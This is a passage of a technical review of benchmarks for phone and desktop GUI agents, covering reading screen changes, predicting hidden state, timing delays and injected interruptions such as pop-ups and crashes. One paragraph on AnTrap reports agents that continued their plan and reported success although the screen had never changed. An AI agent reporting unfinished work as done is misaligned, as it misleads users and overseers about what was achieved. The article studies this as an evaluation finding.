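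Thirteen of the 28 models scored below 50% on these later screens. GPT-5 mini's 38.7% on 333 questions is too low to be chance, so it must have tended to choose the later screen. One possible reason is that the prompt gave the user's goal when the recording included one, and a later screen usually looks closer to that goal. Another is that the true next screen may differ from the current one only by a word in a text box, which is easy to overlook. A phone agent with this tendency might overestimate what a single tap does and mistake a normal intermediate screen for a failed tap.

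Some of these errors may be defensible, because a website's menu can link directly to a page that the person in the recording reached in four steps. The researchers didn't check whether the wrong candidates were also one action away.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* found similar weaknesses on desktop computers. Models had to put three screenshots in order, and sometimes one of the three came from a different recording. People checked every test item. When all three screenshots came from the same recording, the best model was right 65.1% of the time. Models often just repeated the order in which they received the screenshots. They recognised clicks well (F1 up to 0.96) but drags much less reliably (F1 up to 0.76).

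By that time, the best desktop agents were completing more than 85% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, so an agent can succeed without being very good at sorting shuffled screenshots. It receives its own screenshots in order and has a record of what it just did, so it needs this skill less than the ability to recognise whether an action worked. Across five models with published OSWorld results, those with higher EvoGUI scores also tended to complete more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.90), but five models are too few to show how closely the two are related.

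### Predicting what a tap will do on a phone

Most EvoGUI questions are about changes that have already happened. Before an irreversible step, such as sending a payment, an agent also needs to predict what the action will do. Researchers call a model that makes such predictions a world model.

Drawing the next screen in full is hard. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) measured how much of the second image in a pair could be explained by shifting parts of the first, and found that much less could be explained for screenshots than for video frames. This is partly because the video frames were only a quarter of a second apart, but a tap can also replace everything on the screen at once. Much of the new content, such as the headlines in a news app, can't be known in advance.

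In *MobileWorldBench*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025) therefore had models predict in words how a screen would change, using material from AndroidControl and Android in the Wild. In one test, a model saw a phone screen and an action and answered yes-or-no questions about the next screen, such as whether a keyboard would appear. GPT-4o wrote eight questions for each of 500 recorded actions. The researchers then removed questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer when shown the next screen, questions about irrelevant details such as the battery level, and questions that human checkers found wrong or impossible to answer in advance. This left 1,787 of the original 4,000 questions.

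| | Next screen hidden | Next screen shown |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.1% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 60.6% | 70.0% |

If "yes" and "no" are equally common answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 58 after correction for chance and humans score 69. The size of the human lead is uncertain, because on a random subset of 500 questions humans scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.0%, roughly double the uncorrected gap on the full set.

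The right-hand column is more useful for understanding misreading. The two perfect scores follow from the filtering, which removed every question that GPT-4o or the human checkers got wrong when shown the next screen. The filtering did not use Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, but its score still rose from 67.3% to 94.9% when it was shown the next screen. It could read most of the changes after they had happened, so its main difficulty was predicting them. The 2B version gained much less, so it often failed to read the change even when shown both screens. Because the filtering also removed the changes that were hardest to read, the scores in this column are probably higher than they would be on ordinary phone use.

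In the other test, models described the expected change from each of 250 actions, and GPT-4o scored each description out of 15 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The scores separated the models poorly. All the untrained ones scored between 11.8 and 12.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at the yes-or-no questions, was below the middle of the group. The researchers found that it added detailed but invented descriptions of the future screen.

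The choice of judge affected the scores more than the choice of model. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with a Gemini model as the judge in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 11.84 to 9.25. With this judge, GPT-5.2 scored 10.48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.65.

Predicting the results of actions can help an agent choose between them. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues had an agent propose several actions, predicted the result of each, and had a model score how promising each result was. On AndroidWorld, an agent based on Qwen3-VL-235B completed 46.9% of tasks on its own and 49.1% when it scored its proposed actions without predicting their results. Adding its own predictions raised this to 50.8%, and using predictions from a Qwen3-VL-8B model trained on recorded phone use raised it to 54.3%. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro gained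 less, from 63.4% to 66.1%. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so each accounts for almost a percentage point and the smaller gains could be due to chance.

### When the same screen can lead to different results

Humans may have missed some MobileWorldBench questions because the answer depended on something that wasn't on the screen. If so, reading the screen better would not have helped.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) studies state aliasing, in which two histories of phone use end on exactly the same screen, but the same next action leads to different results. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, described the same idea as "perceptual aliasing" in the early 1990s.

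In the notation from the beginning, let Hₜ be the history up to step t, meaning all the captured screens and actions so far:

Hₜ = (O₀, A₀, O₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ).

Two histories h and h′ are aliased if they end on the same screen Oₜ but, for at least one action a,

P(Oₜ₊₁ | h, a) ≠ P(Oₜ₊₁ | h′, a),

so that the next screen has different probabilities depending on which history came before.

For example, suppose an agent has copied one of two discount codes, BLUE42 or GOLD17, each equally likely, and is about to tap "Paste" in an empty text box. The screen looks the same either way because the phone doesn't display what is on the clipboard, but the tap will paste whichever code the agent copied.

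A predictor that sees only this screen can't do better than even odds. Say it gives BLUE42 a probability of q and GOLD17 the rest. A standard way to score such a prediction is to charge −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, measured in bits. The average charge is

−½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q).

The average loss is lowest when q = ½, where it is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A more confident prediction increases the loss, to 1.74 bits when q = 0.9. If the predictor must give one fixed answer, it will be right in one case and wrong in the other. A larger model or a sharper screenshot doesn't change this, because the input is identical in both cases.

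The unavoidable loss is smaller if one case is more common. If the agent has copied BLUE42 nine times out of ten, the minimum loss is 0.47 bits, and always answering BLUE42 is right 90% of the time. The loss is also smaller if the two histories sometimes lead to the same result. The paper shows that, in general, the minimum loss equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero only when the distributions are the same, in which case there is no aliasing.

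The history can remove the uncertainty. If an earlier screenshot shows the agent copying GOLD17, and nothing has replaced it since, a predictor that remembers this has no uncertainty left. The screen therefore leaves out exactly 1 bit of information that the history contains. But having the history available isn't the same as using it well. The paper splits a predictor's loss, beyond that of an ideal predictor with the full history, into two parts:

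excess loss = information missing from the input + error in using the input.

A predictor that sees only the screen lacks 1 bit of the information it needs. The full history supplies that bit, but the predictor can still make mistakes, for instance by overlooking the one screenshot that matters among thirty.

It also matters whether the fact is absent from the screen or just hard to see. *Desktop-Delta Bench* points out that a saved and an unsaved file can look the same except for a single character in the title bar. Missing that character is a state-reading error, because the evidence is on the screen. The clipboard is different, because the screen where the user pastes doesn't show what was copied.

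### Testing hidden state in real Android apps

*The GUI Is Not the State* introduces StateAliasBench, a benchmark published in September 2026 that tests how models handle such cases. It contains 800 "strict pairs", 200 for each of four kinds of hidden state. Each pair consists of two runs in real Android apps that reach the same screen and take the same next action, but have different hidden states and produce different results.

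| Hidden state | Example of how the two runs differ | Shared action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | One run moves a file, the other cancels the move | Search for the file | The file appears, or nothing does |
| Clipboard | Each run copies a different text | Paste | A different text appears |
| Ordered lists | Each run adds the same songs in a different order | Open the music queue | The songs appear in a different order |
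| Timers | One run leaves a timer running, the other pauses it | Wait, then open the notifications | The timer has gone off, or it hasn't |

The researchers compared the complete requests sent to the tested models and found them identical within each of the 800 pairs, so no small difference in the screenshots could reveal the answer. They also repeated 25 of the pairs, running each side three times. All 150 runs gave the expected result, which is good evidence that the hidden state, not random app behaviour, caused the differences in results.

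They tested two models that predict screens rather than choose actions, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B. Given a screen and an action, each writes the next screen as web code, which a browser turns into an image. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, the paper that introduced gWorld, uses web code because models that draw pixels directly have trouble producing readable text.

A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both results right. The table gives the share of pairs correct, with Code2World first and gWorld second.

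| What the predictor received | Files | Clipboard | Ordered lists | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Screen and raw history | 2% / 14% | 51% / 46% | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Screen and true hidden state | 85% / 93% | 100% / 98% | 84% / 84.5% | 95% / 100% |
| Screen and recovered hidden state | 80% / 84% | 85% / 84% | 71.5% / 68% | 81% / 86.5% |

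The zeros in the first row were inevitable. The models received the same input for both sides of a pair and ran without randomness, so they should give the same answer twice, and one answer can't match two different results. The row confirms that the pairs work as intended but doesn't measure the models' ability.

Their scores on single runs are more informative. A model that gives one fixed answer per pair can be right at most half the time, and the models scored 29% and 42% on files. They got nothing right on the clipboard, because they had to guess an arbitrary text of seven to nine characters rather than choose between two known codes.

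Adding the raw history helped a lot with the clipboard but hardly at all with lists and timers. For Code2World, it lowered accuracy on single file runs from 29% to 12%. The recovery results suggest that the history contained the necessary information in nearly all cases, so most of these failures must be errors in using it. Both predictors were designed to work from a single screen, so a long history was unfamiliar input. A general model with more practice at reading long histories might do much better.

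### Recovering the hidden state

The bottom row of the table comes from a two-part system. A small model, trained from Qwen3.5-2B on 2,538 examples, takes the history and outputs, in a fixed format, the hidden state, such as the text on the clipboard or the seconds left on a timer. The system then passes this output to the screen predictor, which needs no retraining.

The small model recovered the exact state in 88.6% of runs, though the researchers made the task easier by telling it which kind of state to look for. It performed well on long histories, averaging 85.3% when they varied the interaction length from 4 to 32 actions. Its average fell to 79.8% when they changed the apps, with 75.5% for files and 72.0% for timers.

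Most of the system's remaining errors started with mistakes in the recovered state. In one comparison, the researchers trained two versions of the small model and passed their output to Code2World. The screen predictions were correct 91.6% of the time on the 621 pairs where both versions recovered the state correctly, and never correct on the 73 pairs where both got it wrong.

However, the jump from 0% to about 80% overstates the screen predictors' ability. As well as giving them the hidden state, the system uses fixed rules to work out what the action will do and describe what the next screen should show. For example, if a timer has 300 seconds left and the action is to wait for 360, the system works out that the timer will have gone off, and its request to the predictor includes an instruction to show a notification that reads "Clock", "Time's up" and "Stop". The predictor only has to turn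 this description into a screen.

The researchers tested how much this help mattered for files and timers, using states recovered by separate models trained for each kind.

| What the request contained | Files | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered state alone | 1% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |
| State and the result of the action | 4% / 14.5% | 0% / 0% |
| State, result and a description of the layout | 26% / 40.5% | 0.5% / 22.5% |
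| Complete request, rewritten for each predictor | 78.5% / 85.5% | 84% / 88.5% |

With the recovered state alone, the predictors got hardly any timer pairs or file pairs right. So the experiment shows that a small model can recover hidden facts from a history, but it gives no evidence that these predictors can reason from those facts to the next screen. The row for the true hidden state has the same limitation, because the predictors received the same complete request there. Writing such rules for four kinds of state is manageable, but a real phone has many more kinds, and each app can add its own.

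### What this means for an agent

The researchers also tried the system on AndroidWorld. An agent proposed three actions, Code2World predicted the result of each, and the agent chose one. The recovered state went only to Code2World, so it could help the agent only by improving the predicted screens.

| Agent | Tasks completed alone | With predicted screens | With predicted screens and recovered state |
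|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 of 116 (56.0%) | 68 (58.6%) | 70 (60.3%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48 of 116 (41.4%) | 52 (44.8%) | 55 (47.4%) |

Recovering the state therefore added two tasks for one agent and three for the other. The paper also describes these as relative gains of 66.4% and 74.8%, but these percentages are large only because the predicted screens had added three and four tasks. With the recovered state, Qwen3-VL-8B completed three tasks it had failed without it, and failed none it had completed. If the recovered state had no effect and tasks were equally likely to change in either direction, all three changes would be improvements about one time in eight.

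All three rescued tasks involved files. In one, the agent had to delete q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3. Without the recovered state, Code2World predicted a screen containing a similarly named file, q2a8_banana.mp3, and the agent swiped up to look for the target until it ran out of steps. With the recovered state, the agent chose to search, found the right file and deleted it. The recovered state added only that the file still existed, which the task already implied. The benefit may have come from giving Code2World the exact file name, so this case is weak evidence that hidden state caused the original failure.

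AndroidWorld wasn't designed to test hidden state, so a small gain there is compatible with a larger gain on tasks that depend on hidden state. StateAliasBench can't show whether agents make that larger gain, because it tests models that predict screens using only the input they are given. An agent can check hidden state by opening another screen, such as a folder to see whether a file has moved or a playlist to see its order.

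Even the clipboard is easy to check. In one group of StateAliasBench pairs, each run pastes the copied text into a scratch note, deletes it from the note and later pastes it elsewhere, and the text is still on the clipboard. An agent could do the same check before pasting a bank account number into a payment form. This takes a few extra steps, but it works even when the user copied the number before the agent started. A better memory wouldn't help in that case, because the agent's history has no record of the number.

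Checking is less useful when the only way to learn the state is to take the risky action, or when the state may change between the check and the action. The agent also has to realise that the current screen doesn't show everything it needs to know. An agent that assumes the clipboard still holds what it copied ten steps ago has no reason to check. Researchers could measure this by giving phone agents the strict pairs as tasks, letting them open any screen, and counting how often they check before acting.

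## Brief events, delays and interruptions

Unlike the clipboard's contents, a brief event appears on the screen, but the agent may miss it if it happens between captures. These gaps also mean that the screen can change after a capture but before the agent's tap arrives.

### What happens between two captures

In each turn of the loop, the model takes several seconds to compute an action, and the agent then waits for the screen to settle before the next capture. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of the delay between capture and action. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and ranged from 4.2 to 15.4 seconds on Android.

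Suppose the model needs five seconds per step and the software waits one second after each action, so screenshots are six seconds apart. The table shows two such steps.

| Time | A message comes and goes | An advert moves under the tap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The software captures a checkout page | The software captures a page with a "Continue" button |
| 1 s | "Card expired" appears at the bottom | The model is working out where to tap |
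| 3 s | The message disappears | The model has settled on "Continue" and is writing out its answer |
| 4 s | The model is still computing | An advert slides up, and its "Install" button covers "Continue" |
| 5 s | The model returns a tap on "Pay" | The tap meant for "Continue" lands on "Install" |
| 6 s | The next capture shows the same checkout page | The next capture shows an app store |

In the first example, no screenshot contains the message, so the model cannot read it and may well tap "Pay" again. In the second, the model read its screenshot and aimed correctly, but the screenshot was out of date. Checking the screen just before tapping would catch this advert, but might miss one that appeared a tenth of a second before the tap.

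If a message lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment, and captures are g seconds apart, the chance that a capture includes it is d / g (when d is smaller than g). For a two-second message and captures six seconds apart, that is one in three. But many messages don't start at random, because the agent's tap triggers them. A two-second message that appears right after a tap is still visible after one second but gone after three, while a page that takes three seconds to load needs the longer wait. No fixed wait suits both. Su and colleagues found that the official scripts for OSWorld agents wait from 0 to 10 seconds.

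Chen and Wang measured the effect of timing with five small tasks, such as clicking a notification before it disappears. They compared a live version with a replay, in which the agent received the same changing screenshots on the same schedule but the chance to respond did not expire. One agent's success fell from 96% in the replay to 29% live. It failed because it responded too late, not because the changing screenshots confused it, since it received them in both versions.

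Another task required clicking a moving balloon. At the three highest speeds, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B never hit it. When the software moved the pending click to the balloon's latest position just before sending it, the agent hit the balloon every time, although the model was no faster. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same kind of update raised success from 0% to 69%. A slow model can therefore still act correctly if something faster keeps its target up to date. These tasks were purpose-built, so they don't show how often ordinary apps cause such misses.

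### Watching the screen while the model computes

Su and colleagues use a second, much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to monitor the screen. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. If a new dialog, an error or a different page appears while the main model is computing, the software cancels the computation and starts again from the current screen. It also discards an action if its target has disappeared, and it ends the wait after an action as soon as the screen seems ready.

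On 100 desktop tasks, the watcher cut the time spent outside the main model's reasoning by 33%. Success rates were about the same, at 68.0% with the watcher and 66.3% without it. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. Those percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, with 58 and 65 successes out of 147, so the gain could be chance, and the evidence for the time saving is stronger. *WaitLens* (2026) applies the same idea only to waiting. It returns a new screenshot when the screen seems ready and keeps the original waiting time as an upper limit.

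A watcher would have to recognise the message within two seconds to help with the expired card. Recording the screen and searching the recording afterwards is easier. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (April 2026) tests this approach.

### Recovering events from a recording

The study's benchmark, DynamicGUIBench, has 149 tasks in ten desktop applications and none on phones. Judging from the published percentages, 85 tasks, more than half, depend on something from a few steps earlier, such as the last setting used. Another 26 depend on brief content in a text or video, and 22 on a list that changes. Only 16 are interrupted by a warning or failed login.

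The best of the existing agents tested, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks, compared with 8.7% for o3 and 8.1% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These three models are far weaker than current desktop agents and completed only 25.8%, 17.2% and 27.2% of ordinary OSWorld tasks, respectively, so missed events can't explain all of their failures.

The researchers' own agent, DynamicUI, receives a recording of the screen. It works in these steps:

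1. A vision encoder processes every frame, and software sorts similar frames into three groups.
2. A model describes the central frame of each group. Another model rates how relevant that frame is to the task, from 0 to 3, and how confident it is in the rating, from 0 to 100.
3. If no frame reaches a relevance of 3, or no rating reaches a confidence of 80, the software doubles the number of groups and tries again.
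4. The agent receives the selected frames and chooses an action.

Two further parts check the agent's record of what it did and advise it on what to do next. With Qwen3-VL-8B choosing the actions, the full system completed 22.1% of the tasks, about ten more than Qwen3-VL-8B alone.

Frame selection accounts for only a small part of the gain. Adding it alone raised success from 15.1% to 17.4%, a gain of three or four tasks. The adviser, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed more. When Qwen3-VL-8B also served as the adviser, the full system scored 11.3%, below the 15.1% achieved with no additions. The reported advantage of frame selection over taking one frame at regular intervals, 22.1% to 16.8%, is based on the full system's score. If the run with regular frames lacked the other parts, the fair comparison is 17.4% to 16.8%, a difference of one task.

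In the study's tables, the full system succeeded on 7 of the 16 interruption tasks, up from 4, and on 4 of the 26 tasks that depend on brief content, down from 5. The study's text gives different figures for the same categories. A recording can preserve an event that the captures miss, but this experiment is weak evidence that DynamicUI finds the right frame. It would help to know how often the frames it selected contained the brief event.

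### Slow models and poor decisions

In real apps, pages change for many reasons while a model computes. In *AndroidDaily*, Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on real phones, using 350 everyday tasks in 94 commercial apps. Each run was limited to 60 steps and 40 minutes. The first three models in the table are general-purpose, and the others were trained specifically to operate interfaces.

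| Model | Seconds per step | All tasks | Tasks in one app | Tasks across apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.7 | 62.0% | 62.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0 | 58.6% | 63.0% | 41.9% |
| Seed1.8 | 7.9 | 46.3% | 48.9% | 36.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 7.0 | 42.3% | 47.1% | 24.3% |
| Step-GUI-30A3 | 2.0 | 29.7% | 33.0% | 17.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 25.6 | 21.6% | 25.5% | 7.4% |

Sui and colleagues examined the failed runs of the three best general models and the three best specialised ones. They concluded that delay was the main problem for the general models, which ran out of time or tapped where the target used to be. In one run, the agent tried to tap a cinema in a list. Before the tap landed, the app inserted an AI-written answer that pushed the list down, and the tap opened a different item.

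The specialised models were usually faster but chose worse actions. Some went back and forth between the same screens until the run ended. In another failure, the agent had to select pizza on a screen that had none, and it tapped scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When asked an ordinary question about the same picture, the model correctly answered that there was no pizza. As with the switches that agents tapped despite knowing their state, the model could read the screen but didn't use that ability when acting.

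The best evidence that delay matters comes from comparing the two Gemini models. They did equally well on tasks in one app, but of the 74 longer tasks that span several apps, Flash completed 44 and the slower Pro only 31. Sui and colleagues attribute Pro's losses to the 40-minute limit. But at its average of 30 seconds per step, Pro would reach the 60-step limit after 30 minutes. It would run out of time first only if it averaged more than 40 seconds per step, which could happen if long tasks slow the model down or if the published average excludes the time taken to carry out actions. Sui and colleagues don't report how many runs timed out or how many taps missed because the page had moved, so it is hard to judge how much delay contributed to the failures.

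Speed alone is not enough, since Step-GUI-30A3 took two seconds per step and completed fewer than a third of the tasks. The contrast also doesn't hold for every model, because GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think was both slow and unsuccessful. Letting a general model think for less time would reduce missed taps but could make its decisions worse.

All these success rates are probably somewhat too high. The judge was a system based on Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models tested. In 879 runs that people had reviewed, the judge counted 274 successes, but only 213 were real.

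### Four tests with injected interruptions

AndroidDaily takes interruptions as they come. Other researchers inject them deliberately, so that they can compare the same task with and without a disturbance.

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) introduces AnTrap, which has 236 tasks in an Android emulator. Each run contains one of ten "traps", such as a pop-up, a blurred part of the screen, an outdated screenshot, a period in which the phone ignores every command, or a sudden jump to the home screen. Some traps imitate the agent's mistakes, for instance by moving its tap 20 to 50 pixels. The researchers tested 16 models, as well as people.

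*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, August 2026) adds 24 kinds of disturbance to AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, one per task. Some change the display, for instance by enlarging text or rotating the screen. Others delay or drop actions, or insert adverts, permission requests, notifications and update prompts. It tests eight models with downloadable weights.

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on 152 tasks in seven popular apps. Its interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, app crashes, permission requests and requests for feedback.

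*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on real phones with 310 tasks in popular Chinese apps. At each step, there was a 20% chance that the phone would repeat the action, ignore it, show a loading page or show a pop-up.

| Benchmark | Model or agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnTrap | People | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| AnTrap | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 66.5% |
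| AnTrap | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 63.6% |
| AnTrap | GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 56.6% |
| AnTrap | GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 47.7% |
| AndroidReality | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% |
| AndroidReality | GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% |
| D-GARA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| D-GARA | GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% |
| D-GARA | AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| MobileBench-OL | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| MobileBench-OL | Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5% | 37.4% |
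| MobileBench-OL | M3A | 40.7% | 16.5% |

Every row shows a drop, and the drop for people was by far the smallest. The drops are hard to compare across benchmarks because the disturbances differ in kind and number. AnTrap also allows three attempts at each task, so its scores are higher than a user who asks once would see. In MobileBench-OL, the average task needs between five and six steps. With a 20% chance of a disturbance at each step, a six-step run has a 0.8⁶ = 26% chance of having none, so the benchmark's small drops partly reflect runs without disturbances.

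Liu and colleagues report drops of 13 to 36 points, but the 36-point drop seems to come from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. For the two UI-TARS models, the undisturbed score comes from the model's original report, so differences in set-up may explain part of the loss. The six GUI-Owl models, which the researchers ran both with and without disturbances, lost 13 to 25 points.

Success also varies between runs even when nothing interrupts the agent. In D-GARA, GPT-4o completed 105 tasks without interruptions and 92 with them, but only 70 tasks in both conditions. It therefore completed 22 tasks only when interrupted and 35 only when uninterrupted. An interruption is unlikely to make a task easier, so most of the 22 must be due to ordinary variation between runs, and so must some of the 35. Chen and colleagues measure robustness as the share of tasks completed without interruptions that the agent completes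 again with them, which counts all 35 as harm from interruptions. Running the uninterrupted tasks twice would have shown how many GPT-4o would have lost anyway.

Chen et al. and Sui et al. both found that large general models coped better with disruptions than specialised ones. In AnTrap, however, the specialised GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct lost an average of 5.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.7. Longer reasoning didn't make models more robust either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1 points and the ordinary version lost 5.8.

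### Which disturbances do the most harm

MobileBench-OL gives the clearest comparison between kinds of disturbance. Each column in this table covers about 77 tasks.

| Agent | Action repeated | Action ignored | Loading page | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.8% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 43.0% | 37.2% | 46.1% | 37.7% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 49.4% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 15.6% |
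| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.9% | 37.2% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| M3A | 22.8% | 16.7% | 22.4% | 3.9% |

Pop-ups lowered performance most for three of these five agents. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored as well with ignored actions and loading pages as it did overall without disturbances, but lost nearly 20 points with pop-ups. A pop-up stays until the agent taps the right element to close it, whereas an agent can often get past the other disturbances by waiting or trying again.

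These pop-ups include adverts and permission requests, which may not be equally hard to handle. In D-GARA, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o still completed every task they had completed without interruption when the interruption was a permission request. Such dialogs have a familiar layout and clearly labelled buttons. A full-screen advert may have only a small cross in a corner, so closing it also depends on grounding. None of the four studies tests the same models on adverts and permission requests under otherwise equal conditions.

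Notifications produced the most dramatic result in AndroidReality. Six GUI-Owl models completed 73.3% of the affected tasks without a disturbance and 13.3% when a message notification appeared. But there seem to be only five such tasks, so the totals would be 22 and 4 successes out of 30. Liu and colleagues also singled out this disturbance because all six models did worse with it, and selecting results that way favours extreme ones. The breakdown by disturbance also counts skipped runs and runs with no result as failures. The 60-point drop is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect, though notifications may well distract agents.

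When a phone drops an action without any warning, trying again usually works. Liu and colleagues found that agents tended to do this anyway, which is why delayed and dropped actions generally did less harm than other disturbances. Retrying can also undo an action that was only delayed, though their tests don't isolate this risk. For example, if the phone is slow to respond to a tap that turns Bluetooth on, a second tap turns it off again. The agent can't tell from a single unchanged screenshot whether the first tap failed or is still taking effect.

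Agents find longer failures harder to handle. In AnTrap's unresponsive-phone condition, the phone can stop responding to commands for up to a quarter of the normal number of steps. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 74.2% to 63.1% and GPT-5.4's from 65.3% to 50.0%, while people's fell only from 94.1% to 93.2%. Liu and colleagues describe runs in which the agent carried on with its plan as if its action had worked, then reported success even though the screen had never changed. This is a state-reading error, because the lack of change was visible in the screenshot.

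AnTrap also tests what happens when the model receives the screen from three steps earlier. Gemini 3 Pro's success fell from 72.9% to 60.2%, and GUI-Owl-7B's from 63.1% to 40.7%. An agent would normally face a shorter delay, but the result shows how much one outdated screenshot can reduce success.

### Recognising, dismissing and resuming

An agent can fail at three points when a pop-up appears. First, it may not recognise the pop-up as an interruption. Liu and colleagues asked GUI-Owl-32B to record an audio clip, which it did when nothing interfered. When a security warning appeared, the agent tapped through to the phone's security settings and stayed there. Each tap was a reasonable response to the warning but unrelated to recording audio.

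An agent that recognises the interruption may still respond wrongly. In one D-GARA task, a map app asks for permission to use the phone's location. If the agent refuses, the app closes because it can't work without the location. The right response depends on the task, so a cautious rule of refusing every request would fail here. The agent in *PrecogUI* (2026) picks the safest button, which can be "Deny" or "Allow only while in use".

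Chen and colleagues also tested update prompts with only an "Install Now" button. These prompts normally offer "Close" as well, and agents usually choose it. Without it, the agent had to go through with the installation and then find its way back. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated 96.2% of its earlier successes with two buttons and 41.3% with one. AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. The percentages are consistent with 26 two-button tasks and 63 one-button tasks for Qwen, and 17 and 43 for AgentCPM, so the two conditions probably didn't use the same tasks. The gaps are still large enough to suggest that much of the agents' apparent skill with pop-ups consists of finding the close button.

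AnTrap and AndroidReality can also miss wrong responses, because both keep the original checks for whether the task succeeded. An agent that accepts a trial subscription and then finishes recording a clip can still count as successful, even though the user might not consider that a success.

An agent can also handle an interruption correctly and then make a mistake when it resumes the task. In D-GARA, GPT-4o had to search a shopping app for a book, but the app crashed after GPT-4o typed the title. It reopened the app and returned to the search page, where the box now contained a suggestion from the app. It then tapped "Search" without retyping the title. Its history showed that it had already entered the title, and it relied on that instead of the screen. An agent with no memory would have read the box again, but it might not have known how far it had got.

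Liu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a "non-trivial fraction" of runs. Some agents restarted the task from the beginning, and others stopped as if they had finished. The researchers don't give the share of failures at each of the three points.

AnTrap's jump to the home screen tests this last point almost alone, because the agent has nothing to dismiss and only has to return to the app and continue. The jump lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 11.1 points, from 74.2% to 63.1%, while pop-ups and similar interruptions lowered it by 9.4 points. GUI-Owl-7B's success rate fell from 63.1% to 26.3%. Resuming is therefore at least as much of a problem for these two models as dismissing a pop-up. People completed 92.8% of the tasks that included the jump, so it hardly made the tasks harder for them.

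Liu and colleagues tried to reduce these failures by having GUI-Owl-7B answer four questions before each action: whether it was repeating a failed action, whether the last action had worked, whether something was in the way, and whether it was still on the right task. Failures with disturbances fell from 60 to 50, and failures without them fell from 44 to 35. The checks helped about equally in both conditions, so they seem to correct general errors more than a specific weakness with interruptions.

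### How often phones are really disturbed

The cost of interruptions to a user depends on how often they happen. If a share f of tasks has one disturbance, the expected success rate is

(1 − f) × undisturbed rate + f × disturbed rate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 74.2% of AnTrap's tasks without interruptions and 64.8% with pop-ups and similar interruptions. If only one task in ten were interrupted, we would expect a success rate of 73.3%. Both benchmarks from August disturb every task, so their results show how fragile an agent is, not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

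None of the four studies bases its disturbance rates on counts from ordinary phone use. Wu and colleagues chose a rate of 20% per step. In AndroidReality, an affected run drops 8% of actions or delays 15% of them by 1.5 seconds. Gan and colleagues came closest to field evidence. They ran three agents on 600 everyday tasks in more than 30 apps on physical phones and reviewed the recordings step by step to decide which kinds of trap to include, but they didn't publish how often each kind occurred. Reviewers also checked whether each trap was plausible on a phone, which is a weaker test than whether it is common. *RealGUINoise* (2026) adds full-screen incoming calls, but covering more kinds of disturbance doesn't show how often each one occurs.

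Real rates would also differ between users. Someone who uses free apps will see more adverts, and someone with a slow connection will see more loading screens. Some of AndroidReality's disturbances are permanent settings. When Liu and colleagues made the display more compact, average success on the affected tasks fell from 59.4% to 12.5%, and agents often repeated taps where the target would normally have been. They picked out this setting, too, because all six models did worse with it. But a compact display affects every task for a user who keeps it on, so even a much smaller drop could matter more than an occasional advert.

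Researchers could count real interruptions with existing technology. They could record ordinary agent runs on volunteers' phones, mark each interruption, and publish the rate per hour or per task. They could then use those rates to weight the results of tests that inject interruptions.

### Training on disturbances

Gan and colleagues trained two small models by trial and error, rewarding runs that completed the task. They trained one version on ordinary tasks and ten others on one kind of trap each. Another version met all ten kinds in random order. All used 600 training tasks that didn't overlap with the test tasks. These are the results for GUI-Owl-7B:

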